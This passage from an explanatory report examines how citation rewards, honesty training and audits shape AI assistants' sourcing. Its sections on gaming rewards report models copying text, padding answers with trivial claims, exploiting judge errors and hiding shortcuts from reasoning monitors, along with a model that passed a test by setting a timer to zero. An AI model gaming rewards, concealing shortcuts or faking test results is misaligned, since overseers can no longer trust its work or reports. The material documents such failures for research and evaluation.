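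Economists who study accident law often assign the cost of a harm to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. If an AI assistant invents a case, that is usually the provider, whose software can look up every citation before the user sees it. If the assistant misdescribes a real case, it may be the lawyer, who has to read the case anyway. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* likewise argues that different kinds of false citation need different methods of checking. It seems fair to hold providers responsible for errors that a feasible automatic check would have caught, and lawyers responsible for whether a real authority supports their argument. Both could be at fault for the same filing.

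Providers would object that liability could lead them to refuse all legal questions, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Limiting liability to negligence reduces that risk, since a company that ran the available checks would not be liable for any remaining errors. A company that ignored a credible complaint would have a much weaker defense.

A rule based on complaints rewards companies that make complaining difficult. Maier found that only about one in ten news sources who spotted an error told the newspaper, partly because they thought it would be futile. A company could meet the rule by hiding its complaint form and deleting its records early, unless the law also required it to keep both available.

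## Turning the norms into training targets

Fines and complaints come after someone has relied on a false answer. Developers can act earlier by scoring how well a model backs its claims and training it on the scores.

The first such systems used people as graders. In December 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and collect passages, and that was trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of factual questions and 67 percent of questions that called for an explanation. But an answer backed by a quotation could still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. In 2024, Chengyu Huang and colleagues replaced the human graders with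 automatic scores for correctness, citation recall and citation precision. A Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, trained this way, did better than GPT-3.5 on their tests.

### One citation reward, step by step

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, published the whole formula behind the citation reward for their model, which has eight billion parameters and writes long answers from web searches. The calculation has five steps:

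1. Software splits the answer into claims and records which passages each claim cites.
2. For each cited claim, a judge model reads the passages and rates their support, r, as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). It also decides whether they are relevant, p, which is 1 or 0.
3. For each claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. If it does, r is 0, and otherwise r is 1. In both cases p is 1.
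4. Each claim gets the score f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0.
5. The reward is 0.6 × the average of f + 0.4 × the share of cited passages that the search really returned.

Suppose the assistant gives the resident four claims about the bridge:

| Claim | Citation | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks in two girders | Their report, which says so | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They found them in March, on a routine visit | Their report, which gives only the month | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
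| The bridge will reopen in autumn | The council's home page, which doesn't mention the bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A girder is a large supporting beam | None, and none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of f is 0.67 and both cited pages are real, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.8. Half of that comes from citing pages that exist. An answer with real links and no supported claims would still earn 0.4.

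To update the model, the training procedure compares several answers to the same question. If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The first answer's advantage is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.14, or about 1.4. The procedure makes every token of that answer more probable in proportion to this advantage, including the tokens of the claim about autumn, even though its citation was worthless.

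During training, the model's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test of questions about scientific literature, graded on citations as well as content. But the citation reward may have contributed little. When Shao and colleagues split one training run into a branch with the reward and a branch without it, the two performed about equally well, and in the main run they used it only for the first 650 steps. They credit the gains to another reward, based on checklists that a second model wrote for each question from search results and revised during training. Their model had already learned to cite by imitating answers from GPT-5, so a citation reward might do more for a model that hasn't.

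### Rewards for finding, using and marking sources

An agent that searches for one short answer can reach it by luck. Suppose a user asks which firm is repairing the closed bridge in the town where a certain novelist was born. An agent that knows one large bridge-repair firm in the region may name it without finding the town. If the guess is correct and the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces guessing as much as careful research.

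Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, therefore had a language model break each training question into statements with blanks to fill, such as the town and the bridge. A statement counts only if the agent names what fills the blanks, the cited pages support the completed statement, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the final answer. Without the last condition, an agent could collect credit for some other bridge with two cracked girders. The reward is

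(1 − α) × a + α × a × s

where a is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, s is the share of statements that count, scaled against the best attempt at the question, and α is 0.3. Because a multiplies both terms, a wrong answer earns nothing, however well it is cited.

The results for the larger of their two models, which has 30 billion parameters, were:

| | Before reward training | Reward for the right answer only | Citation reward added |
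|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on BrowseComp, a hard web-search test | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |
| Pages cited per answer | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Supported statements, out of 10.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The last two rows cover only questions that all three versions answered correctly. Training on the right answer alone made the model worse at supporting its statements, which is a good reason not to assume that training for accuracy will also improve sourcing. The citation reward reversed this decline, though about a third of the statements still lacked support.

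The two parts had to be balanced carefully. When Zhang and colleagues also gave their smaller model citation credit for wrong answers, its BrowseComp score fell from 17.5 to 13.3 percent, because training then reinforced some wrong answers that had good citations. The method also needs questions that someone has built from known facts, and an ordinary question such as "Why is the bridge shut?" has no ready list of statements to fill in.

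In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model without using a judge model to score it. They removed a citation from a passage in a computer science paper, and the model had to search for the missing paper and select it. It could only select papers that its search returned, so it couldn't invent one. It earned 1 for choosing the paper that the author had cited and 0 for any other. With only 350 training passages, a model with four billion parameters improved from 49.4 to 59.8 percent on papers from the following year. GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7 percent, and Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, reached 72.0 percent.

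This reward is fast to compute and needs no grader, but it treats the author's choice of citation as the correct one. The model gets no reward for citing another paper, even if that paper supports the passage just as well. If computer scientists cite about as carelessly as medical researchers, the reward will also sometimes teach the model to reproduce a bad citation.

None of these rewards measures whether the model used the source it cites. Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues found a way to train for that in SelfCite (2025), by removing documents and watching the probability of the claim. Their reward is

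ln P(claim | cited text only) − ln P(claim | everything except the cited text)

If the probability of "two girders" is 0.8 with the inspectors' report alone and 0.3 with only the other documents, the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 1. If the other documents include the newspaper story, the second probability stays at 0.88 and the reward falls to about −0.1, although the report is the better source. The method raised citation quality on a test with long documents by up to 5.3 points. It would work best where the developer has already removed the copies.

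Developers can also change how a model represents a citation. Most models treat a marker such as "[2]" as the same symbol whatever document it refers to. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave each marker an internal representation averaged from the words of its document, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on example answers instead of a reward. Across three sets of questions, the model's combined score for citation recall and precision was 53.2, compared with 50.3 for the best earlier method, and its score for correct content was 24.3, compared with 20.7.

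They also found that training a model on answers with citations can make its output less correct than training on the same answers without them. They suggest that citation markers disrupt writing habits the model learned earlier. Their method reduced this harm, but a developer who tracked only the citation score wouldn't notice the drop in correctness.

### How models game a citation reward

A source nearly always supports a sentence that the model copied from it. In a collection of answers that people had checked, sources failed to support 12.2 percent of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9 percent of those they copied, according to Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. If s₁ is the support rate of a model's own sentences, s₂ the rate of its copied ones and ρ the share it copies, then

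share of supported sentences = s₁ + ρ × (s₂ − s₁)

With those figures, a model that increases the share of sentences it copies from one fifth to four fifths raises its score from 0.90 to 0.96, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable than before.

Models learn this. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the share of supported sentences, with and without two common safeguards: a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a penalty for copied text.

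| | Before training | Support reward alone | With drift penalty | With copy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences | 87.1% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Text copied from sources | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 60 | 37 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Questions declined | 6.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |
| Expected facts found in the answer | 45.5% | 27.6% | 41.8% | 20.2% |

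Each version scored higher even though it found fewer of the expected facts. The copy penalty stopped the copying, but the model then declined to answer most questions.

Their remedy is to score each sentence instead of the whole answer. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote most of it, it adds something to the question, and the sources support it. The credit rises with the checker's confidence in that support, so a barely supported sentence gets little. Training then compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question. In one of their examples, an answer contained a copied sentence, one that added nothing, and a good one. Ordinary training reinforced all three equally, while the new method reinforced only the good one and discouraged the other two.

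At the median of 20 combinations of model and question set, this cut the share of unsupported sentences among those the model wrote itself by 38 percent and raised the number of supported sentences per answer by 46 percent. Human annotators checked answers from one of the four models and found that the share of its sentences that were unsupported fell from 33.2 percent before training to 24.8 percent after.

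The method requires one extra check per sentence, and it still counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. More seriously, it doesn't reward the model for declining to answer. After training, the models declined fewer questions, including fewer of those the sources couldn't answer. A developer would have to add a reward for declining when the evidence is missing, such as the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose.

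Copying is sometimes right, as when a lawyer quotes a contract, and a quotation is the easiest kind of claim to check. But the wording of a reward can favor copying where nobody wanted it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 as DR Tulu, and its instructions to the judge describe a fully supported statement and its source as "almost identical". A judge that follows these instructions closely will mark down a good summary. It may also pass "The bridge is a danger to drivers", copied without attribution from a story that attributes the words to Councillor Ortiz.

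Adding trivial claims is another easy way to raise the score. In the table of four claims about the bridge, the definition of a girder earned full marks. If the assistant added four more such sentences, the average of f would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 and the reward from 0.8 to 0.9. Deleting the claim about autumn instead would raise the reward to 0.93, but neither change would teach the resident anything more.

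Pham and colleagues counter padding by testing for empty sentences, which are those the checker would accept given only the question. When they removed this test, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3 to 19.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues instead use a checklist and divide the score by a fixed number of statements, so padding adds nothing and omissions lower the score. But this requires someone to know in advance what a full answer contains.

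A model can also cite pages that merely repeat its claim. If the assistant has already concluded that three girders were cracked, it can search for "three cracked girders" until it finds a website that copied the newspaper's misprint. That page supports the sentence, so it would earn every reward for support described here. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per answer, which stops an agent from citing everything it finds, but 20 copies of one story would still count.

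The obvious check is to count original sources instead of pages, as in the checklist by Zhao and colleagues. This is hard to do well because software misses paraphrased copies, and a strict version penalizes honest answers that have a single good source. Developers might do better to reward the assistant for citing the earliest source it retrieved, which would at least favor the inspectors' report over its copies.

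Finally, a model can learn to exploit its judge's errors. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found it right on 95.1 percent of 164 statements, but those statements came from the model before reward training gave it a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. The judge may err far more often once training has favored the statements it gets wrong.

Shao and colleagues saw signs of this. The versions of their model with the highest training rewards weren't always the best on outside tests, and the researchers suspect this was partly because the model had adapted to the training judge. The model that writes their checklists also adds penalties for bad habits it detects in the answers, such as copying passages to improve citation precision, so the checklists can respond to some tricks as they appear. This requires more calls to a second model throughout training, and it helps only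 with habits that model detects.

A judge from a different model family that isn't used in training is a more dependable check. Pham and colleagues had two such judges compare whole answers. All three rival training methods had raised the average reward from 83.5 to between 90.2 and 92.7, yet neither judge preferred their answers to those of the untrained models. Developers can't use such a judge to train the model, because it would then stop being independent.

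### Rewards for admitting a fault

The rewards described so far score what an answer contains. Several norms also require speakers to disclose something unflattering, for example that a claim has only one source or that an earlier statement was wrong. Training a model to do this is harder, because the grader's best evidence of a fault is often what the model itself says about it.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut, such as citing a page it never opened. The grader deducts c points if it learns of this, and has a probability q of noticing without help. A model that admits the shortcut loses c points for certain. A model that says nothing loses q × c on average. Silence is therefore better by

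(1 − q) × c

Suppose a model loses 1 point for a shortcut if it discloses it or the grader notices it. If the grader notices 30 percent of undisclosed shortcuts, staying silent scores 0.7 points higher on average than disclosing. A larger penalty widens that gap.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an accidental experiment. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

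The fall of 61 percent mostly reflects a change in the model's vocabulary, not progress. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

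OpenAI had published a different approach, which it calls confessions, in December 2025. After GPT-5-Thinking answered, the researchers asked it for a report that listed the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it had followed each one, and where it was unsure. A judge model scored the report only for honesty. The score had no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model didn't lose reward by admitting a fault. In one test, the model had to write code that ran impossibly fast, and it passed by setting the timer to zero, which it admitted in its confession.

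Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it did so in 10 percent of cases, it would have failed to admit nearly half of its misbehavior. OpenAI found that training improved honesty only modestly, and that many missed confessions occurred because the model hadn't detected its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't get a model to admit mistakes it hasn't detected.

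The habit of admitting mistakes may spread beyond the cases used in training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors in simple question-and-answer exchanges, and they also became more willing to reveal hidden objectives in other tasks. But those objectives came from written instructions in the prompt. The paper leaves open whether a model would find it harder to put into words an objective it had acquired through training.

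Confessions that carry no penalty let a model keep cheating unless someone acts on them. But if developers respond to each confession by lowering the reward for the answer, the model again has a reason to stay silent. Courts have the same problem with lawyers who cite invented cases, and handle it by imposing smaller fines on those who admit it. Developers can go further and base penalties on evidence other than the confession. The tool log shows whether the assistant opened a page, so training can penalize the assistant for not opening it, and score its statement about whether it did only on whether the statement matches the log.

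Milder disclosures need the same care. "I found only one source", "this is my inference" and "I couldn't open the report" make an answer look weaker. If a judge model gives higher scores to answers without such sentences, training will remove them and leave the weaknesses in place.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, to avoid even white lies, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. These rules apply to what Claude says in its own voice, not to a role or a persuasive essay that a user has requested. Anthropic also asks Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional in whatever field it is working in. When it helps a journalist,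 for instance, it should check facts and sources as an excellent journalist would.

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids lying and tells the model to express uncertainty when it matters to the user. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Most benchmarks reward guessing, which conflicts with this ranking. Both documents cover honesty much more than sources, and neither explains what a citation should contain in as much detail as ODNI's Directive 206.

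The belief standard in Anthropic's document also leaves a gap, because a model could sincerely assert something without evidence. For example, it could say that a small-town bridge has two cracked girders because it "believes" this, when its training merely made the words probable. Requiring calibrated confidence partly closes the gap, since a model with no evidence should be unsure.

Some evidence suggests that training moves models toward these standards. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that, in conversations typical of real use, a monitor flagged 4.8 percent of answers from its model o3 as deceptive, compared with 2.1 percent from GPT-5-Thinking. But the monitor read the models' reasoning, and Google's accident shows that evidence in the reasoning can disappear while the behavior continues. Calibration tests are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare stated confidence with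 the right answers. Their results are mixed. Claude Fable 5 was close to the standard when the evidence was easy to find, but GPT-5.6-sol was clearly overconfident.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the documents, because the companies also changed many other things between models. To measure that effect, a company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the honesty rules and one without, and publish both results.

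### Which norms make good targets

A training target has to be visible to the grader, quick to check, clear enough for graders to agree on, and hard to game. The norms differ widely in how well they meet each of these criteria.

| Norm | Visible to the grader? | Time per check | Agreement between graders | Easiest way to game it | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cited page supports the claim | Yes, with the page | Seconds | Fairly good | Copying, trivial claims | Yes, with added checks |
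| The model used the source it cites | Only with access to the model | Seconds | No graders needed | Little tested | Promising |
| The source is close to the facts | Partly | Minutes | Good only with fixed steps | Citing famous outlets | In constructed cases |
| The sources are independent | Rarely | Up to a morning | Little tested | Citing rewritten copies | In constructed cases |
| Confidence matches accuracy | Where the answer is known | Instant | No graders needed | Hard, with a proper score | Yes |
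| Inference is marked as inference | Yes, with the sources | Seconds | Middling | Leaving out inferences | As a small part of the reward |
| Others can test the claim | In the log | Seconds | Little tested | Inventing plausible reasons | Mostly unnecessary |
| The speaker admits errors | Where the error is known | Seconds | Little tested | Staying silent | Yes, with a separate reward |

Of these norms, calibration makes the best training target, because the score needs no judge and the model can't improve it on average by misstating its confidence. However, a developer can only score claims whose answers are known. A trivia question can be scored at once, but a forecast about the bridge has to wait until autumn.

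Developers can use constructed cases to train models on two of the harder norms. For example, a developer can write an inspection report, a newspaper story based on it and several copies of that story, then reward the model for finding the original and counting only one source. The developer knows where each document came from, so checking the model's answer is instant and exact. The invented documents that Metales and colleagues used to test how models respond to repetition could be a starting point. It is unclear whether the skill would carry over to the web, where an editor may have cut the credit to the inspectors.

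Openness to challenge needs little training, because software can keep the searches and saved pages regardless of what the model does. Correction notices are also mainly the company's job, but the model should admit the error when the resident comes back with the inspectors' report.

Developers who train for several norms also have to decide how to combine the scores. If they average them, a model can make up for a low score on one norm with a high score on another. An answer that scores 0.9 for support and 0.1 for marking its inferences averages 0.5, the same as an answer that scores 0.5 on both. If they multiply the scores instead, the first answer gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.25. But early in training, when most answers fail on at least one norm, most of the products are close to zero and the model has little to learn from.

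## Turning the norms into audit criteria

An auditor can assess each norm separately instead of combining them all into one reward, and can spend a morning checking a single claim. But the results have to convince people who didn't do the grading, including the company whose assistant did badly.

### Six steps

Suppose a transport ministry wants to know how well an assistant backs its claims about closed bridges. The audit would have six steps:

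1. Choose the questions, for example 300 that residents really asked. A list of famous bridges would flatter the assistant.
2. Collect the answers, along with the date, the product version and copies of the cited pages.
3. Write the standard. Graders can't apply "well sourced" consistently, but they can apply "the linked page gives the number of girders".
4. Grade the answers, without telling the graders which assistant wrote them.
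5. Check the graders, by having at least two people grade the same answers separately and comparing any judge model with them.
6. Report the results, including the size of the sample, how well the graders agreed and what kinds of fault they found.

A choice at any of these steps can change the result by more than the difference between two assistants.

### An audit by 22 broadcasters

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest audits by journalists so far. The BBC had published a smaller one that February. For the October audit, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, based on real searches, to the free versions of four assistants. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to questions about local and national matters,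 without knowing which assistant had written each answer.

The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization" (adding a point of view that the source doesn't contain). They called an issue significant if it had a material effect, for example if an inaccuracy could mislead a reader.

| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
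|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

The last column leaves out misquotations, which bring the EBU's overall figure for accuracy to 20 percent.

Gemini has a large effect on the totals. Without it, about 34 percent of answers had a significant issue and 18 percent had a significant sourcing issue. Yet Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors, so an audit of sourcing alone would have ranked the assistants very differently from an audit of accuracy alone.

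Part of Gemini's result may come from how the broadcasters worded their questions. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini made wrong or unverifiable sourcing claims, typically by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU suspects that Gemini was following the instruction only by naming the broadcaster. Few ordinary users would type such an instruction. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep assistants off their sites, so the assistants had better access to good sources than usual.

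The choice of questions also affected the results. 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup.

Each broadcaster's project team reviewed every significant issue its journalists had recorded to check whether the evidence supported it. This catches false alarms but is less likely to catch faults that a journalist missed. The EBU doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

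The results are for product versions that their makers have since replaced, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Such figures can change quickly. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two studies. The EBU expressed interest in repeating the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still included the 45 percent figure in July 2026.

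### A list of sourcing faults

The study's most durable product may be its list of what can go wrong. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines 14 sourcing faults in five groups:

| Group | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | No sources at all; key claims without a source | Perplexity named five children of Vladimir Putin without a source |
| Unsuitable sources | Irrelevant; too many or too few; out of date; wrong kind, such as satire; little editorial control; partisan | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, citing a BBC page from 2006 |
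| No support | The source doesn't contain the claim | ChatGPT gave precise figures for China's exports that neither of its sources contained |
| Hard to check | Paywalled, in another language or only a home page; invented links | Copilot backed an answer in English with a documentary in German |
| Wrong attribution | Denying that an outlet covered a story; crediting an outlet without linking to it; crediting an outlet with an agency's report | Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with text that came almost entirely from news agencies |

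This list is more useful to a developer than a single grade for sourcing, because an invented link and a satirical source need different fixes. Software can find missing sources and dead links, but a person has to identify most unsuitable sources. The toolkit itself calls editorial control "inherently a question of judgement".

The list has no entry for cases where several links lead back to one origin, although the fault about agency reports comes close. In one of its examples, a short version of the Curveball problem, Gemini supported a statement about Greenland by linking to another conversation with Gemini. The list also omits unfaithful citations, which can't be detected from a finished answer.

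### How NewsBench captured expert judgment

Having 271 journalists grade answers every month would be expensive. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI evaluation company Forum AI, instead had experts write the standards and used AI models as judges to apply them.

The company interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they assess political information. It turned their answers into guidelines for judging the quality of sources, the truth of claims and political neutrality. Specialists, such as an investigative reporter with decades on one beat, then graded sample answers independently, and the company revised the guidelines until agreement among them stopped improving. Where specialists still disagreed, a senior expert chose the final label.

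Next, the company fitted a judge model to each task. The judge graded answers that the experts had already labeled. Where its grades differed from the experts' labels, an AI coding agent proposed changes to the judge's written instructions. Wilde and colleagues repeated this until agreement leveled off, then tested the judges on answers not used in the fitting.

They measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa:

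α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

They scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of a judge's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels that the judge finds. Both measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

| | Between experts (α) | Judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet or not | 0.69 | 0.97 |
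| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Claim true or false | 0.39 | 0.75 |

The experts agreed most on a source's type, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and least on whether a claim was true. Suppose two experts each reject 20 of 100 claims. Chance alone would make them disagree on 32 claims, so an α of 0.39 means that they disagree on about 20. Each expert then rejects only about half of the claims the other rejects.

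Most of these disagreements were about strictness, not facts. One claim stated that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence justified "most". A rule for words like this might help. A companion paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), sets a minimum α of 0.67 for the company's standards. The α for the truth standard is clearly lower, so the senior experts' decisions matter a great deal for this task.

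The judge's weighted F1 of 0.75 on truth also makes it look better than it was. About a fifth of the test claims were false, so a judge that approved every claim would have scored 0.71, just above the company's target of 0.70. If true and false claims count equally, the real judge scores 0.69 and the one that approves everything scores 0.44, so the real judge was still useful.

### Why one grader isn't enough

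Intelligence agencies have a similar problem with their standards. In 2019, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested whether people can reliably grade analysis against Directive 203. Fifteen raters used a scale based on the directive to grade 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Despite training, individual raters had poor reliability. Averaging several raters' scores was much more reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters.

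A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single grader's reliability, r, is 0.4, the average score of three graders has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, and the average of fifteen reaches 0.91. Averaging raises reliability this much only if the graders make different mistakes, and judge models often make the same ones.

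Narrower questions can help too. Directive 203 requires broad qualities such as clear and logical argument, whereas NewsBench sorts sources into six types. In medicine, following GRADE's fixed steps made pairs of raters far more reliable than relying on overall impressions did. An auditor could replace "Does the answer explain its uncertainty?" with "Does the answer give a probability for the reopening date?" and "Does it say what the estimate is based on?" However, a good explanation in an unexpected form may fail both questions.

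### What NewsBench found

Wilde and colleagues asked four models 3,135 questions, using the versions available on May 10, 2026. Almost half the questions came from places where people discuss politics, such as Reddit. Experts wrote roughly a quarter, and the company generated the rest.

| | Source quality (0–100) | Answers free of false claims | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 82.2% |
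| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% | 74.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 70.1% |

To assess neutrality, the judge first classified the question, because a user who asks for a one-sided argument should get one. Among the answers that failed and clearly leaned one way, most from the first three models leaned left and most from Grok leaned right.

Claude cited the best sources, but about four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. GPT-5.5 had by far the best record on truth but a middling one on sources. A model can do well on one measure and not the other because the source score depends only on the type of source and whether a state controls the outlet. An assistant that misreads an official inspection report gets the same score as one that reads it correctly. The score doesn't yet penalize invented sources, and it excludes answers that cite nothing.

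GPT-5.5's lead is harder to interpret because the judge that checks claims runs partly on GPT-5.5. The judge can search the web, which reduces the risk that it will repeat GPT-5.5's mistakes, but grading the same answers with another company's model would be a better test.

The source scores are also imprecise for individual answers. Goldfarb and colleagues found that their judge's score for a whole answer differed from the experts' by 12.8 points on average, more than the 7.8-point gap between the best and worst models. Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent bias toward one model's habits would not.

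In the same paper, Goldfarb and colleagues compared the judge with two that coding agents had designed without expert labels. In spotting poor sources, the expert-guided judge agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. They take this as evidence that capable models can't replace expert input. But the agents had never seen the experts' definition of a poor source, so part of the gap arose because they had to guess it.

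Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a Forum AI study of the same four chatbots in May. It reported that 90 percent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. When an audit counts every answer that fails at least one criterion, the failure rate rises with each criterion the auditor adds. If answers fail each of three unrelated criteria 20 percent of the time, about half will fail at least one.

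### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Claude's record on truth looks much better claim by claim. Only 4.30 percent of its claims were false, but its answers contained 17 claims on average. If e is the share of false claims, n is the number of claims in an answer and errors occur independently, then

share of answers with a false claim = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For Claude this gives 1 − 0.957¹⁷, or about 53 percent. The measured figure was 41 percent, and the other models show the same pattern:

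| | False claims | Claims per answer | Answers with a false claim, if errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85% | 13.9 | 11% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.07% | 11.5 | 30% | 25% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.62% | 19.0 | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30% | 17.0 | 53% | 41% |

This is probably because errors cluster. An assistant that opens the inspection report for the wrong bridge will get the number of girders, the date and the cause of the closure all wrong, so the three errors fall in one answer instead of being spread across three.

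However, differences in answer length could explain part of the gap. Suppose half of Claude's answers had 4 claims and half had 30. The average would still be 17, but if errors were independent, only about 45 percent of answers would contain a false claim, because most of the short answers would have none. Wilde and colleagues could settle this by publishing the number of claims and errors in each answer.

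Counting by answer also penalizes thoroughness. An assistant that gets 2 percent of its claims wrong will make at least one error in about 10 percent of answers with five claims and 33 percent of answers with twenty. Grok had a lower rate of false claims than Claude, but more of its answers contained a false claim, probably because they were longer. Counting by claim instead rewards padding, because an assistant can lower its error rate by adding obvious truths.

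Longer answers are also more likely to fail because of a mistake by the judge. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of the judge's rejections were correct or defensible. If that holds for Claude's answers, the judge wrongly rejected about 0.6 percent of all the claims in them. At that rate, roughly one in ten answers with 17 claims would fail even if they were flawless.

An auditor should report both rates, along with the average number of claims. Grading how serious each error is, as the EBU did, would also help. Wrongly telling a resident that the bridge is open is more serious than getting the inspection date wrong.

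### The developer interface or the public product

The day before the 2026 midterm elections, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

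Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the public website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

The same dispute arose in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes a Meta spokesman calling an election test "meaningless" because it used the developer interface instead of the company's public assistant. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* then reported that the public versions of Claude and ChatGPT did give more accurate answers in some cases.

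There are good arguments for auditing either the public product or a developer interface. Voters use the public product, with its hidden instructions, search tool and safeguards. A developer interface lets an auditor fix the model version, send thousands of questions and repeat the test later. NewsBench used developer interfaces, turned on web search and asked for a high level of reasoning, so its results may differ from what someone with a free account sees. The EBU used the free products, so its journalists had to generate the answers one conversation at a time.

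An auditor can do most of the testing through the developer interface and put a random sample of the same questions to the public product. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference in error rates from chance. If each answered a different set of 300 questions, with an error rate near 14 percent, a difference of up to about six percentage points could easily be chance. Asking both the same questions usually narrows that margin.

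### Compared with what?

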